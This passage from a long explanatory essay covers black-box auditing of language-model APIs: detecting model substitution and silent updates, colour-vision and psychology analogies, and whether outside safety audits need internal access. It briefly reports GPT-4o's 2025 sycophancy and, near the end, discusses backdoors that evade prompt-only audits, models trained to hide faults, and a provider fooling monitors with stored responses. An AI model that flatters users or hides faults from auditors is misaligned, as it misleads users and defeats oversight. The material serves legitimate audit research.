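Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.8 percent) matched a different model. Zhang and colleagues also checked both methods on six endpoints they had set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3 percent of the time and missed substitutes 5 percent of the time. For the equality test, the false-alarm rate was 4.7 percent and the miss rate was 18.7 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should fail by chance, so most of the mismatches probably reflect real differences.

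LLMmap's finding that something differed is more reliable than the model names it gave. At two services, it identified endpoints labelled GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, scored 3 percent, so GLM-4-9B was probably not the model answering. It may have been a stronger model missing from LLMmap's list, or GPT-5 with different settings.

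Some matches also make little sense as fraud, because the apparent substitute is more expensive than the advertised model and the reseller would have had nothing to gain. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. The evidence of substitution is stronger for DeepSeek Reasoner at service A, which matched the non-reasoning DeepSeek Chat and scored 39 percentage points below the official version on AIME, but the service may have switched off reasoning rather than changed the weights.

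By contrast, LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent there, compared with 84 percent through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, but they couldn't confirm this from the text alone.

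## Can users detect that a provider has changed a model?

The tests in the previous section compare an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve. A customer who wants to know whether a model has changed can instead compare the endpoint's answers with its past ones. If the API returns logprobs, this costs cents a year and can catch very small changes. Finding out what changed and why is much harder.

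### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In mid-2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the first draft, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

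But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was good at identifying primes. The March version often listed the divisors it needed to check, then gave an answer without checking them.

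Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 percent. But these were drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, so they were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, which had no factor below 30. Calling a number composite if its last digit is even or 5, and prime otherwise, would also score about 84 percent on a similar mix of primes and composites. Chen and colleagues judged the March version's reasoning mostly sound in the eight cases they inspected, but they also quote an answer containing the false claim that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The 84 percent is therefore weak evidence that the March version could test for primes.

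The change in style is much clearer. Both versions were told to think step by step, but the June version did not follow the instruction, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 percent, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Software that ran those answers directly would have broken, even though the code itself had improved. With the marks removed, 70 percent of the June answers passed, compared with 52 percent in March.

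Narayanan and Kapoor explain such results by separating capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which capabilities a prompt brings out. They see no evidence in the study that GPT-4 had lost a capability, but they accept that a user whose prompts stop working may not care about the difference.

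OpenAI had given the two versions different dates, so the study measured updates that customers could already see. Catching unannounced updates requires repeatedly testing the same model name. *ChatLog* (2023) did this by recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily or monthly. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5 percent.

Small shifts in a model's answers may be chance. Chen and colleagues gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8 percent of the March version's answers changed, as did 7 percent of the June version's. Between the versions, 27 percent of answers differed. The researchers needed the repeat runs to tell how much of that 27 percent came from the update.

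### What kind of update was it?

An outsider who can collect logprobs for the whole vocabulary can narrow down what the provider changed. This uses the model's image, the subspace that contains all its logits. Finlayson and colleagues proposed the following reading in 2024:

| Logits for the same prompts | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
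| Different | A few new directions | LoRA update |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

In the toy model from earlier, token C's logit is always A's plus B's, and D's is always A's minus B's. Suppose a prompt used to give the logits (2, 1, 3, 1) and now gives (1, 3, 4, −2). They have changed, but both relations still hold, so the output matrix is probably the same. If the provider had instead changed D's row from (1, −1) to (1, −2), the prompt would give (2, 1, 3, 0), and D's logit would no longer equal A's minus B's.

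A LoRA update to the output matrix adds only a few directions to the image, as the experiment with Gemma showed. Finlayson and colleagues suggested looking for this pattern but left finding an efficient method to later work.

If the provider applies LoRA only to the attention layers, as developers often do, the update would look like a new hidden prompt. A different image could also mean that the provider has switched to another model rather than fine-tuned the old one. Even the first row holds only if an unchanged model returns the same logits each time, which is rarely true.

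### Why identical requests get different outputs

Some of the variation in a model's outputs is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. But the logprobs also vary. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up billions of products, often in 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding has many chances to change the result.

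A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides up the sums, so a customer's logprobs depend partly on how busy the server is. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab that traced the variation on a single graphics processor to this cause. Successive requests may also reach copies of the model on different hardware, which Finlayson and colleagues suspected was happening with OpenAI's API.

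These errors are usually tiny, but they can change the text even at a temperature of zero. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one ranks higher. The chosen token then becomes part of the prompt, so everything after it may differ too.

### Logprob tracking

Load and routing make logprobs fluctuate around an average, while an update usually moves the average itself. Logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced in December 2025, looks for that movement. The auditor sends "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. After doing this N times in each of two periods, the auditor averages each token's logprob within each period and calculates

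S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of tokens that appeared and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token i's two averages. If a token is missing from one response's list, the auditor gives it the lowest logprob on that list.

As in the equality test, the auditor shuffles the responses between the two groups many times to see how large S can get by chance. Suppose a token's logprobs were −1.50, −1.52 and −1.51 last week and −1.57, −1.56 and −1.58 this week. The averages differ by 0.06. There are 20 ways to split six readings into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference that large, so the result could easily be chance. With ten readings from each week and again no overlap between the weeks, only 2 of 184,756 splits would give a difference as large as the observed one.

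Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made the copies by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They compared logprob tracking with the equality test from the previous section and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The score in the table is the probability that a test reacts more strongly to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

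| Method | Score | Smallest share of deleted weights it could reliably detect | Hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Equality test | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour. Logprob tracking's clearest advantage is its price, since the uncertainty ranges for the first two scores overlap. It also reliably detected one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single conversation, a far smaller change than a provider would normally release.

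LoRA updates were harder for every method to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiment used the same learning rate for both, and developers usually set a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect.

### Suspected changes on live APIs

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Fireworks had 9 changes across 14 endpoints, and OpenAI had none across 19. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

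The alarm was much less sensitive here than in the laboratory. To avoid false positives, the researchers reported a change only if S exceeded 1 and was far above its usual level for that endpoint. An S of 1 means the listed tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. OpenAI could have made many smaller updates without triggering the alarm.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier detections, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one detected change looks harmless. On an endpoint from the provider Chutes, the listed tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens to text.

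S doesn't indicate what caused a change. Both fine-tuning and a move to new hardware can shift the averages, and the researchers count both as changes because either could affect a customer's results. A provider that wanted to hide an update could recognise the "x" requests and return stored logprobs. Customers of the leading closed models can't use the method because those models return no logprobs.

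### One model name, many configurations

A provider may change its servers constantly while considering the model unchanged. In their study of OpenAI's system fingerprints, Ristea and Mavroudis fixed everything the customer controls, including the prompt, the account and the random seed. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was the steadiest of the six model names, but it still returned 37 different fingerprints in 11,600 responses, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8 percent of those responses. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

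The fingerprints seem to depend partly on the model and partly on many other things that change from one request to the next. The undated name "gpt-4o" shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation, and none with the May or November versions.

OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what a fingerprint covers, so a new fingerprint doesn't mean that the outputs changed. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that most of these configurations differ too little for a coarse monitor to detect. A more sensitive monitor would first have to be calibrated to this normal variation, or it would keep raising false alarms.

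Users sometimes notice a change even though the model's name stays the same. In April 2025, GPT-4o became unusually eager to agree with people. OpenAI blamed a training update that had given too much weight to users' immediate approval, and reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

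### The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of a decline that users noticed first. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained that Claude had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

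| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much Claude reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Weaker answers, unless the user raised the setting |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| New system prompt limiting the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | 3 percent drop on one internal evaluation |

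None of the three changed the model's weights. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so while Claude Code got worse, a customer tracking Claude through the API would have correctly concluded that the model had not changed. Even a monitor running inside Claude Code would have missed the bug if it used only short, fresh sessions.

Users described the symptoms fairly accurately. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude reasoned less and had become more likely to start editing code before investigating it. These findings fit a lower reasoning setting and a bug that deleted reasoning, but they would also fit a smaller or quantized model, and session files alone could hardly have ruled those out.

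Part of the apparent decline in reasoning may also have come from how Claude Code stored its transcripts. An analysis had put the drop at about 67 percent by late February. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that a new display setting had probably affected the analysis, because it left reasoning out of stored transcripts without reducing it. He also said two February changes would have had an effect, including the launch of Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn. The reported drop and the February changes came before the first of the three changes in Anthropic's account, so that account may not explain everything users saw.

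Anthropic could use its records to distinguish between explanations that users could not tell apart. In another comment, Cherny examined five transcripts in which Claude had invented details such as a software version. The records showed that every request was set to high effort, so the new default effort level had not caused the errors. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns with invented details, and Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause.

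Even with this access, Anthropic was slow to diagnose the problems. It began investigating in early March, but its own evaluations did not reproduce them at first, and it needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults.

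### Shared mistakes as evidence of ancestry

A model with a new version number may be newly trained, or it may be an old model with some extra training. Li tries to tell these apart using the obscure questions from the size estimates described earlier. Two models that know the same fact will give the same correct answer even if they are unrelated. But if both wrongly say a town was founded in 1847, when they could have guessed any of hundreds of years, they may have inherited the mistake from a common source.

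For each pair of models, Li takes the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers and keeps those that both models got wrong without refusing. The similarity score is the share of these on which they gave the same wrong answer. The median score for pairs of models from different companies is zero.

| Score | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | Same base weights, if the models also know mostly the same facts |
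| 0.10 to 0.30 | Common ancestor, followed by further training or distillation |
| Below 0.10, on at least 10 questions | Retrained |

To count as knowing mostly the same facts, two models must both be right on at least 60 percent of the questions that either gets right. The results suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes retrain a model between versions whose numbers differ only after the decimal point:

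| Models | Questions both got wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | – | 0.56 |
| Each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 11 to 48 | below 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0.00 |

The result for Opus 4 and 4.1 agrees with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after pretraining. The other Claude and GPT-5 results have no such confirmation, and Li calls them suggestive because each comparison within a model family rests on only 7 to 71 questions. Claude models refuse many obscure questions, which leaves few wrong answers to compare. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on 3 of 33 questions, and a fourth match would have moved them out of the "retrained" group. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had no matches on 15 questions, but this would happen about 9 percent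 of the time even if their true match rate were 15 percent, which would indicate a common ancestor.

A low score also can't show whether a model was trained from scratch or heavily reworked from an older base. Two models can score high without sharing weights. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.38 on 21 questions, although they come from rival companies. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 against models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and it can't have inherited its weights from all four. Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text from several other models. A company could also train a new model on text from its own older one, so two of its versions might share many mistakes but no weights.

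## Does behaviour reveal mechanism, in networks or in brains?

Shared mistakes can have more than one cause. Psychologists have long faced the same kind of problem, because they usually observe what people do and have to infer the mechanism behind it. One of their clearest successes, in colour vision, used nearly the same mathematics as the recovery of a model's output matrix. But some mechanisms produce exactly the same behaviour, and no amount of behavioural testing can tell them apart.

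### Three dimensions of colour

In a colour-matching experiment, an observer sees a test light next to a mixture of three fixed lights, called primaries, and adjusts the brightness of the primaries until the two sides look the same. Three primaries are the fewest that let people with ordinary colour vision match any test light. Sometimes the observer has to add a primary to the test light instead of the mixture, which counts as a negative amount. According to *Deriving the cone fundamentals* (Wandell, Goossens and Brainard, 2024), Thomas Young explained the need for three primaries in 1802 by proposing that the eye has three types of receptor. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell published matching data from himself and his wife.

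The physicist David Brewster thought the three colours were a property of light rather than of the eye. Maxwell found that two lights that looked the same could look different through a coloured filter. The filter would have changed physically identical lights in the same way, so these lights must have differed in a way the eye had not detected without it.

We can write this as algebra by dividing the spectrum into N narrow bands. Bands centred every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780 give N = 81. A light is then a list e of 81 energies, one per band. The table K has 81 rows and three columns, and gives the sensitivity of each type of cone receptor to each band. The eye reduces the light to three numbers, Kᵀe, and two lights match if they produce the same three numbers.

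The experimenter can't see K. What the matches provide is another table, C, which lists how much of each primary an observer needs to match one unit of light in each band. Matching is linear, meaning that the match for two lights added together is the sum of their separate matches. It follows that

C = KA

where A is an unknown 3-by-3 matrix. This has the same form as UΣ = WG, the equation for the output matrix that an outsider recovers from Q = WH. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, show what the missing information consists of. It is nine numbers, the sensitivity of each of the three cones to each of the three primaries. More matches don't help, because any invertible 3-by-3 transformation of the table predicts the same ones, as Wandell (2015) explains in lecture slides.

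| | Colour vision | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden table | Cone sensitivities, K | Output matrix, W |
| Table recovered from behaviour | C = KA | UΣ = WG |
| Dimensions | 3 | 8,192 in LLaMA 65B |
| Unknown numbers | 9 | 67 million in LLaMA 65B |
| What removed the ambiguity | Colour-blind observers, then recordings from cones | No practical method yet |

The comparison is inexact because a vision researcher chooses and measures every light that enters the eye, while an API customer never sees the hidden vectors that W multiplies. In both cases, the measured dimension can also be lower than the number of cone types or hidden dimensions. Four types of cone would still produce three-dimensional matches if a later stage of the visual system combined their signals into three, and GPT-2 Small's outputs showed only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

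### How colour-blind observers settled the cone sensitivities

Some colour-blind people lack one of the three types of cone and need only two primaries to match any light. In the 1880s, Arthur König realised that their matches could identify the cones if their remaining two types are the same as everyone else's. Wandell and colleagues give a simpler version of the calculation, which works even if the experimenter doesn't know which primaries the observers used.

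Suppose there are only three bands (short, middle and long wavelengths) and that a cone's sensitivities to them are s, m and l. The first observer lacks the long-wavelength cone. To this observer, one unit of short light plus one of long looks the same as one unit of middle. Each of the observer's cones must respond equally to both sides, so

s + l = m

In this invented example, the observer's real cones have sensitivities (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2). Both satisfy the equation, but so do (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and this observer's matches can't show which pair is right.

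A second observer lacks the short-wavelength cone instead. For this observer, four units of short light plus one of long match two units of middle:

4s + l = 2m

A cone that both observers have must satisfy both equations. Subtracting the first from the second gives m = 3s, and then l = 2s. The shared cone is therefore (1, 3, 2), up to scale. Comparing each of these observers with someone who lacks the middle-wavelength cone identifies the other two cones in the same way.

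Wandell and colleagues applied their method to colour-matching data from the 1930s and 1950s. The resulting sensitivities agreed with the current international standard to within about 25 percent over most of the spectrum. However, no one had tested the observers' genes to confirm which cones they lacked, and the researchers replaced one implausible curve with the corresponding curve from another group of observers. Stockman and Sharpe (2000) avoided the uncertainty about missing cones by measuring sensitivities in 29 colour-blind people whose genes they knew.

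Baylor, Nunn and Schnapf (1987), in *Spectral sensitivity of cones of the monkey Macaca fascicularis*, provided an independent check by recording directly from single cones in monkeys. The cones' responses predicted human colour matches well. Researchers had inferred the right answer from behaviour, but only after adding evidence from people with a different set of cones. There is no obvious equivalent for closed models, because no provider offers versions of its model that each lack one known dimension.

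The ambiguity did not matter for many purposes, and engineers used standard matching data for decades before anyone had identified the cones' sensitivities. Maxwell's matches alone could not have shown that the physiologist Ewald Hering was wrong to think the eye's pigments encode colours as opposing pairs. Wandell and colleagues point out that the data would have been just as useful for colour photography if Hering had been right.

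### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked how much an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output.

Two machines each have one button and one lamp. Machine A has two states and switches between them at every press. Machine B has four states and counts presses from 0 to 3 before starting again, with the lamp on at 1 and 3.

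| Presses | State of A | State of B | Lamp on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | 0 | Off |
| 1 | On | 1 | On |
| 2 | Off | 2 | Off |
| 3 | On | 3 | On |
| 4 | Off | 0 | Off |

Machine B stores more than machine A, but the extra information never affects the lamp. Someone who can only press the button can't tell which machine is inside. They can work out the simplest machine that behaves this way, which is A, but the device might still be B.

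Moore also showed that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. For example, a machine might behave exactly like A for a million presses and then stay off forever. An experimenter who stopped after 999,999 presses could not tell it from A.

A limit on the number of states solves this second problem. If two machines with at most n states each can be told apart, some sequence of no more than 2n − 1 inputs distinguishes them. With four states, seven presses are enough. A language model with a maximum prompt length is also a finite machine, but the guarantee is useless for it. There are more than 10³⁶ possible prompts of just eight LLaMA tokens, so outsiders depend on assumptions about the model's design.

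### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

Psychologists met the same obstacle in the 1970s, when they argued about what happens when people imagine an object. Some thought the mind stores something like a picture, and others thought it stores abstract statements about the object. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not show which view was right.

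In one of his examples, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. Response times rise with the angle, which seems to suggest that people turn a mental picture until it is upright. A picture model would store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate the grid in small steps. But a description model could store a list of lines, lengths and angles, and change the number for the overall tilt in equally small steps. If a step covers 10 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds, both models need 240 milliseconds to straighten a letter tilted by 120 degrees.

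Anderson's general argument divides a theory of the mind into three processes. Encoding, E, turns what a person sees into an internal representation. A transformation, T, changes that representation, and decoding, D, turns the result into a response. Now take a different kind of representation, and let f be a rule that translates each state of the first kind into a state of the second without losing any distinctions. A rival theory can then use

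E\* = fE
T\* = fTf⁻¹
D\* = Df⁻¹

where f⁻¹ translates back. Carrying out the three steps in order gives

D\*T\*E\* = Df⁻¹ fTf⁻¹ fE = DTE

so the rival theory predicts the same response to everything. The translations cancel just as the rotation cancels in (WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh. Behaviour tests a representation and its processes together, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions and that differences in representation can affect performance. The theorem shows that a rival theory exists, but its weak point is that the rival may have to translate back and forth at every step, and it matches the original's timing only if it can do this quickly enough. Anderson acknowledged that knowing how fast the brain performs each operation might rule out some rivals,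 but said that no one knew enough about these speeds. He also noted that the rival theory is often simpler than the formula suggests, as in the letter task, where changing one number replaces rotating a whole grid.

Anderson still saw a use for behavioural research, because a theory that makes wrong predictions is wrong whatever representation it uses, and so is every theory equivalent to it. He also looked for evidence beyond behaviour. Simplicity favoured a single abstract code for pictures and words, but efficiency favoured separate codes, just as computer languages store lists, grids and strings differently to handle each efficiently.

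Anderson expected that only decisive physiological evidence could settle the matter, and thought none existed at the time. Some researchers had cited findings that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. He replied that both halves could use the same kind of description and differ only in what they do with it. Later studies found activity in visual areas of the brain when people imagine things, which fits the picture theory better. But Anderson's reply applies to these studies too, because the location of brain activity doesn't show the form in which the brain stores information.

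### Copying a model's behaviour through its logits

A recent line of work on language models bears on both sides of this argument, because it may let an outsider recover a model's behaviour without learning how the model produces it. The work starts from the large table of logits in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, which Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty published in October 2025.

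Each row of the table stands for an opening text, and each column for a continuation followed by one more token. If the opening is "The capital of", the continuation is "France is" and the token is "Paris", the entry is the model's centred logit for "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A model has logit rank d if no table of this kind has a rank above d, however many openings and continuations it includes. Then d numbers can summarise everything about an opening that affects what the model writes next.

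No one can build the complete table, so the researchers measured samples of it in five small open-weight models. One of these, Mamba, does not use attention. They found that the singular values shrink steadily, with the i-th roughly proportional to

i^(−α)

If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank can approximate the table to a given accuracy no matter how large the table grows, but below 0.5 the required rank grows with the table. For OLMo 7B, α was about 0.54, and most of the other trained models were also slightly above 0.5. An untrained copy of OLMo 1B had an α of about 0.37, so the structure comes from training and not just from the design.

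Low rank means that the logits for some openings are approximately linear combinations of the logits for others. In the toy model from earlier, the logits for the third prompt were twice those for the first minus those for the second. If the same relation held after every continuation, an outsider could generate a reply to the third prompt without sending that prompt to the model. At each step, the outsider would append the reply so far to each of the first two prompts, combine the two sets of logits and draw the next token.

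Golowich, Liu and Shetty tried this on OLMo 1B with 50 target prompts taken from Wikipedia. For each, they used the outputs for other passages to generate five continuations of 15 tokens. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's real ones than those of any baseline, including an earlier version of OLMo from partway through training. The method still beat the baselines when the other prompts were random strings of tokens, although the errors were larger.

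The researchers first had to send the target prompt with many continuations to find the right combination of openings, so the experiment did not show that an outsider could get a reply to a prompt without ever sending it. They suggest that a different model could supply the combination, since the relations between openings are similar across models, but they left this for later work.

They also proved that exact low logit rank is equivalent to a very simple kind of network, an input-switched affine network. It keeps a list x of d numbers. After reading token z, it multiplies the list by a matrix that belongs to that token, and it gets its logits from another matrix, B:

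x′ = A_z x
logits = Bx′

The proof uses a version in which the matrices can also change with the position in the text. A model can be written as a network of this kind with d numbers if and only if its logit rank is at most d.

Such a network has no attention heads and no stack of layers. If a transformer had exactly low logit rank, the network would give the same probabilities after every text but compute them differently. The network isn't unique either, because replacing x with Rx, A_z with RA_zR⁻¹ and B with BR⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged. This is Anderson's construction again. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed these networks in 2017 because they are easy to interpret, but interpreting the network would not explain how the transformer works.

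### Can an outsider learn the copy?

In December 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an outsider can learn such a copy efficiently by querying the model's logits. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size, text length and similar quantities. Sampled text alone would not be enough in general, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a noisy parity problem, in which the learner must work out which bits determine an unreliable answer. Most computer scientists think no efficient method can solve this problem from samples.

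The proof allows for rank that is only approximately low, as in real models, but it requires the approximation to improve quickly as the rank d rises. The error must fall at least as fast as 1/dᶜ, for some sufficiently large constant c. When Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2 1B, it fell as roughly 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error means multiplying the rank by 1,024, so the theorem does not yet cover the models that motivated it.

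The learner must also be able to send any text and receive a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is far more access than closed models offer.

To demonstrate their method, the researchers ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. The copy had a rank of 4,000 and produced readable but clumsy text, such as "One day was a little girl". A model of that rank, written out in full as an input-switched network, would need 16 million numbers for each token in its vocabulary, making it far larger than TinyStories-8M. The form of a copy therefore has little to do with the original's design.

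### Full access to a microprocessor

Seeing inside a model may not be enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the similar assumption that seeing inside a brain would let us understand it. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know how this chip works, so the researchers could check their results against its actual design.

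The researchers simulated the chip on a computer, which let them record all 3,510 transistors and disable any of them. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. A careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, but a transistor performs a small step in an operation such as addition, which one game may need when another doesn't.

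Other methods were similarly misleading. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, just as some brain cells respond to particular features of an image, but those transistors had no special role in producing brightness. Statistical summaries of activity across the chip picked up real patterns, such as the clock signal, but did not reveal how the chip is organised.

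The experiment is strong evidence that complete data about a system are not enough to explain how it works, a warning that also applies to anyone who has a language model's weights. It is weaker evidence that the methods can't work, because the researchers tested them on only three games, none designed for the experiment. A researcher who could write programs for the chip could run one that only adds numbers and see which transistors it uses.

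It also doesn't make behaviour a good substitute for access. Someone who saw only the screen could not even tell whether the games were running on a 6502 or on a modern laptop imitating one. Someone with full access could at least rule out the laptop. Engineers do eventually understand such chips, by using their wiring.

### Is an API easier to study than a brain?

An API customer has some advantages over a neuroscientist and some serious disadvantages.

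| | API customer | Neuroscientist |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a trial | Each request can start from the same state | Subjects learn, tire and remember earlier trials |
| Known design | Nearly all models belong to one family | The overall design is part of what researchers want to find out |
| Calibration | Open-weight models with published dimensions | Animals, patients and other people's brains |
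| Recording from inside | Impossible | Possible for a small share of cells |
| Disabling a part | Impossible | Possible in animals, and sometimes in people through injury or surgery |

Experiments are much easier to repeat on a language model than on a person. An API customer can send the same prompt thousands of times, then change one word and send it again, and nothing carries over from earlier requests unless the customer includes it. A person who has already seen a puzzle can't forget it before the next trial. Rounding errors and unannounced updates do make the model's answers less stable than this suggests.

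Knowing the design family helps even more, because it rules out most of the alternatives. Moore's experimenter had to consider every possible machine. An API customer who assumes the model is a transformer, which is usually right, can infer the dimension of an internal vector from the rank of a set of logits. Colour science had a similar advantage once Young proposed a small number of receptor types, each with a fixed sensitivity.

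The disadvantages matter most for questions about computation. A single look inside machines A and B would be enough to count their states. Damaging the part of B that stores the number 3 would also tell them apart, because B would then fail at the third press while A carried on. An API customer can do neither. Changing the prompt can show that a piece of information affects the answer, but not where the model stores that information or how many steps it takes to use it.

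Open-weight models make up for some of this, because researchers can use them to compare a method's answer with the truth, as Jonas and Kording did with the 6502. This works well for width, which the developers publish, but much less well for mechanism. No one has a full account of how one of these models computes an answer, so a theory based on an open model's outputs usually can't be checked against a complete answer either. The exceptions are small parts of models whose workings researchers have traced in the weights, and networks built to work in a known way.

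## Can black-box inference replace direct access in a safety audit?

A safety audit is an outside check on whether an AI system could cause harm, for example through a dangerous ability, a bias or a hidden aim. Outside auditors of closed models have mostly had little more than a customer's access, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Since 2025, they have tested this by training models to have known faults and measuring how often auditors with different tools find them. Auditors could catch openly misbehaving models from outputs alone, but could not reliably expose models trained to hide something. Access to internals helped in some tests, but in others it made no difference or made the auditor do worse.

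### The case for direct access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. The auditor has to guess where the faults might be and, as with Moore's machines, can't prove that there are none, however many harmless answers come back. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, can easily escape such an audit because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger.

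White-box access gives the auditor other ways to search for faults. They can use gradients to find prompts that produce harmful answers. They can alter the activations directly, which may expose faults that are hard to trigger with a prompt. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it still has abilities that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open-weight models and then worked on the closed ones.

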